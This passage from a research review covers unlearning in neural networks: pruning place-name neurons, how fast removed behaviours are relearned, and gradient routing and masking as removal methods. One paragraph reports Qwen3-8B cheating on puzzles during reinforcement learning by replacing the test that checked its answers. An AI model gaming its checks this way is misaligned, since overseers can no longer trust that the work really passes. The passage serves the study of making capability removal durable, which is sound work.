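In DistilGPT2, another small model, pruning the place-name neurons lowered F1 from 0.434 to 0.385, while pruning the same number of random neurons as a control lowered it much further, from 0.443 to 0.219. Recovery was also slower after random pruning. The ranking evidently didn't pick out the neurons most important to the task in that model.

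Lo and colleagues then looked at which layers represented the concept after retraining. Before pruning, DistilBERT's last layer had the largest share of the neurons that distinguished place names (22%). After retraining, the largest share was in layer 4 of 6 (20%), and the last layer's share had fallen to 9%. In the larger GPT-2, the concept spread fairly evenly over the layers. However, the measure ranks each neuron against all the others, so removing the top half could move the remaining neurons up the ranking even if their activations hadn't changed.

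The neurons that took over the concept had often responded to related words before. One neuron in layer 5 of DistilBERT originally responded most to "1970", "Bronze", "Administrative", "Thoroughbred" and "Egyptian". After two epochs, its top words were "Palestinian", "Maltese", "Egyptian", "Venezuelan" and "Damascus". By the eighth epoch, "Bronze" had returned to the list, so the neuron had combined its old role with the new one.

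This would be consistent with the behaviour returning through neurons that already carried part of the signal. But other neurons had no obvious earlier connection to the concept, such as one that went from responding to surnames like "Wilcox" and "Peterson" to responding to places like "Congo" and "Delhi". In DistilGPT2, the words that activated most neurons most strongly stayed similar whether or not those neurons took on the concept. Lo and colleagues warn against drawing a definite link.

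### Relearning compared with learning

A network that never had a behaviour can also learn it, so the time a removed behaviour takes to return means little unless it is compared with the time such a network takes to learn it. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, but for behaviour they suppressed by fine-tuning instead of by removing neurons.

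Researchers trained a small language model on an artificial grammar with four levels, in which every symbol could be written in six interchangeable ways. They then fine-tuned it on text that used only three of the six. The model soon stopped producing the other three, but it could still interpret them. Replacing a permitted form with an excluded one in the input hardly changed the model's internal representation, and the model still predicted correctly what came next. It lost this ability only after orders of magnitude more training.

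The researchers next retrained the model on the full grammar, starting from different points in the fine-tuning, and compared it with a randomly initialised network. When they started after the behaviour had disappeared but while the representations remained, the model relearned the upper three levels faster than the new network learned them. When they started after the representations had disappeared too, the model relearned only the top level faster. The lowest level always took longer to relearn than to learn from scratch, because retraining first had to undo the suppression. Relearning time therefore depends on how strongly training has suppressed a behaviour as well as on how much information survives. This comparison used a single random seed.

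Luo and colleagues attribute the slow loss to random variation in the training updates. If each update moves a weight by about $\eta$, then $t$ updates in a constant direction move it $\eta t$, while $t$ updates in random directions move it only about $\eta\sqrt{t}$. Moving a weight a distance $d$ therefore takes $d/\eta$ steps when the direction is constant and $d^2/\eta^2$ when it is random. Cutting the learning rate to a third should make suppression, which follows a constant direction, take three times as long, and the loss of information, which is random, take nine times as long. Their measurements at three learning rates fit this pattern.

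The researchers found a similar gap in a model trained on English and French and then on English alone. It stopped writing French long before the 100th step, but its representations of French deteriorated only after about that point. If they reintroduced French text before then, the model recovered French immediately.

In *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026) studied two-layer networks that had learned to detect several combinations of inputs. The networks were small enough that the researchers could read from the weights which neurons detected which combination. They suppressed one combination completely while preserving the others, then retrained the network until it detected 80% of the suppressed cases. The table gives the median number of epochs this retraining took, with a limit of 60.

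| Method of removal | Retrained on the removed combination | Retrained only on other combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent: train the network to get the target wrong | 7 | 37 (54% of runs never recovered) |
| Task vector: subtract the weight changes that come from learning the target | 10 | 14 (17% never recovered) |
| Distillation: train a student network to copy the old one on other data | 17 | No run recovered |

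After gradient ascent or task-vector removal, the weights still pointed in almost exactly their original directions. The distilled student had a new arrangement of weights and was the closest of these networks to one that had never learned the target. The student took about twice as long to learn the target, and never learned it from unrelated data. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) applies the same idea to language models by training randomly initialised students to copy models with suppressed abilities.

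Recovery from unrelated data also occurs in larger models. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026), models regained forgotten answers after training on questions with the same format about different people or things, but not after training on the same subjects in another format. An editor could therefore accidentally undo a removal by training the model on data that doesn't contain the removed material.

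### Choosing the neurons before training

Developers can reserve some neurons before training and train the network to put the unwanted material there, rather than searching for the right neurons afterwards. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) do this in *Gradient Routing* by multiplying the gradients by a mask that depends on the training example. A mask of 0 stops the example from changing a part of the network, and a mask of 1 lets that part learn from it normally. After training, they delete the reserved neurons and briefly retrain the network on acceptable data to repair the damage.

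Researchers tested gradient routing on a small language model trained on children's stories, treating stories that mention forests or trees as unwanted. When they labelled only some of the unwanted stories, gradient routing removed more of the unwanted behaviour than *data filtering*, which trains a new model without the labelled stories. The removal also held up better after retraining on 64 unwanted stories. When they labelled all the unwanted stories, data filtering was the most durable method. Gradient routing was then about as durable as RMU, which scrambles a finished model's representations of a topic, after correcting for the general damage routing caused. Performance on the other stories fell in proportion to the amount of routed data.

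The damage was also large in a model with 700 million parameters, where Cloud and colleagues routed words related to virology to reserved neurons. Deleting those neurons raised the prediction loss by 1.69 on specialised biology texts and by 1.94 on general text. The removal became selective only after a short repair. After that repair and some retraining on biology, the loss was still 0.18 above its original value on the biology texts and 0.03 above it on general text.

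Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a variant called *selective gradient masking*, which treats three kinds of training example differently.

| Training example | Network while predicting | Units that learn |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as unwanted | Complete | Reserved units only |
| Labelled as acceptable | Reserved units set to zero | All other units |
| Unlabelled | Complete | All units |

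The second row teaches the rest of the network to work without the reserved units, which the developers set to zero when training ends.

The main test used a model with 254 million parameters, trained on Wikipedia, with biology as the unwanted subject. The researchers reserved 64 of the 4,096 feed-forward neurons and one of the 32 attention heads in each layer. They then retrained the model on biology until it predicted biology articles as well as an ordinary model did. RMU's effect was gone after 50 steps. The table compares masking with two models trained on filtered data. The weak filter excluded biology articles, and the strict one also excluded medicine, chemistry and earth science.

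| Model | Steps to relearn biology | Cost to general knowledge | Cost to related subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 325 | −10% | 7% |
| Strict filter | 350 | −15% | 67% |
| Selective masking | 350 | 5% | 38% |

A compute penalty of 5% means an ordinary model could match the result with 5% less computation. The filtered models have negative penalties because they used the same amount of computation to train on more general text.

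By this measure, removal by masking was as durable as hardly training the model on the subject at all. The masked model's general weakness could have explained part of this, so Shilov, Cloud and colleagues repeated the test with filtered models whose training they had stopped early, at the masked model's level of general knowledge. Masking was still about as durable as weak filtering. The masked model relearned biology faster at first, however, which suggests that masking had removed some of it only superficially.

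However, the model was already weak at biology before the researchers removed the reserved units. An ordinary model could have matched its performance with 85% less computation before the removal and 99% less after it. Much of the effect therefore came from the model learning biology badly. With a looser version of the masking, the figures were 30% before removal and 88% after.

Both methods can work even on unwanted examples that nobody labelled, an effect Cloud and colleagues call *absorption*. Once the reserved units help to predict some unwanted material, they also reduce the error on similar unlabelled examples, which leaves less for other neurons to learn. In a bilingual test, the remaining network learned only as much from 144 million unlabelled Spanish words and word parts as an ordinary model would learn from about one million.

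In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) applied routing to a behaviour instead of a subject. They trained Qwen3-8B on arithmetic puzzles that it could pass by cheating, for example by replacing the test that checked its answer. They added two sets of neurons to each feed-forward layer, the first of which was to be deleted after training. When an automatic check detected cheating, training on that attempt changed only the first set. Before the deletion, the model cheated in this way on up to 38% of attempts. Afterwards, it almost never cheated in any way, and it solved about 16 percentage points more puzzles than before the training. When they trained the model without routing, deleting one of the two sets left cheating at 22%.

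Routing often led to worse performance on the intended task than other methods did, possibly because some useful skills ended up in the neurons that Ward and colleagues deleted. They also found only weak evidence of absorption. In their main experiments, they measured cheating right after the deletion, so it's unclear how long the improvement would last through further training.

### Restored or built anew?

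These results support the view that surviving information speeds up relearning. Relearning took 50 steps after RMU, while a model trained on filtered data needed 325 or more, a difference that would be hard to explain if no information had survived. But that information is not necessarily stored in spare copies of the removed neurons.

In the experiments by Kodama and colleagues, the neurons that had detected the target were still there with slightly different weights. When the network was retrained, an average of 91% to 100% of the movement in those weights was along the line of the original change. Random movement would give about 42% for a combination of four inputs. The same neurons could therefore recover their old function without help from duplicates.

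If a behaviour returns after neurons have been permanently deleted, those neurons can't have recovered, but several other explanations remain. *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (2026) tested six methods of removing Van Gogh's style from an image generator, including ConceptPrune, which deletes neurons. The researchers froze the edited model and trained a small set of new weights on 2,000 images in that style. After 100 steps, the style appeared in at least 81.5% of the images from the ConceptPrune model. The new weights must have used signals that survived elsewhere in the model, learned the style from the examples, or both. Applying the same training to a generator never trained on Van Gogh's work would be the right comparison for separating these explanations.

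Cloud and colleagues suggest another reason pruned models relearn quickly: it's very hard to find every part of a mechanism after training. If an editor removes three of the four neurons that a behaviour needs, retraining has to replace only those three. This would look like redundancy from the outside, although none of the four neurons duplicated another.

An experimenter could test redundancy directly by deleting the chosen neurons from two copies of the model. One copy would also lose the neurons most correlated with the chosen ones, and the other would lose the same number of random neurons. Both copies would need similar general performance before retraining. If the correlated neurons help the model recover the behaviour quickly, the first copy should relearn it more slowly. Comparing both copies with a model that never learned the behaviour would show how much of the recovery is new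 learning.
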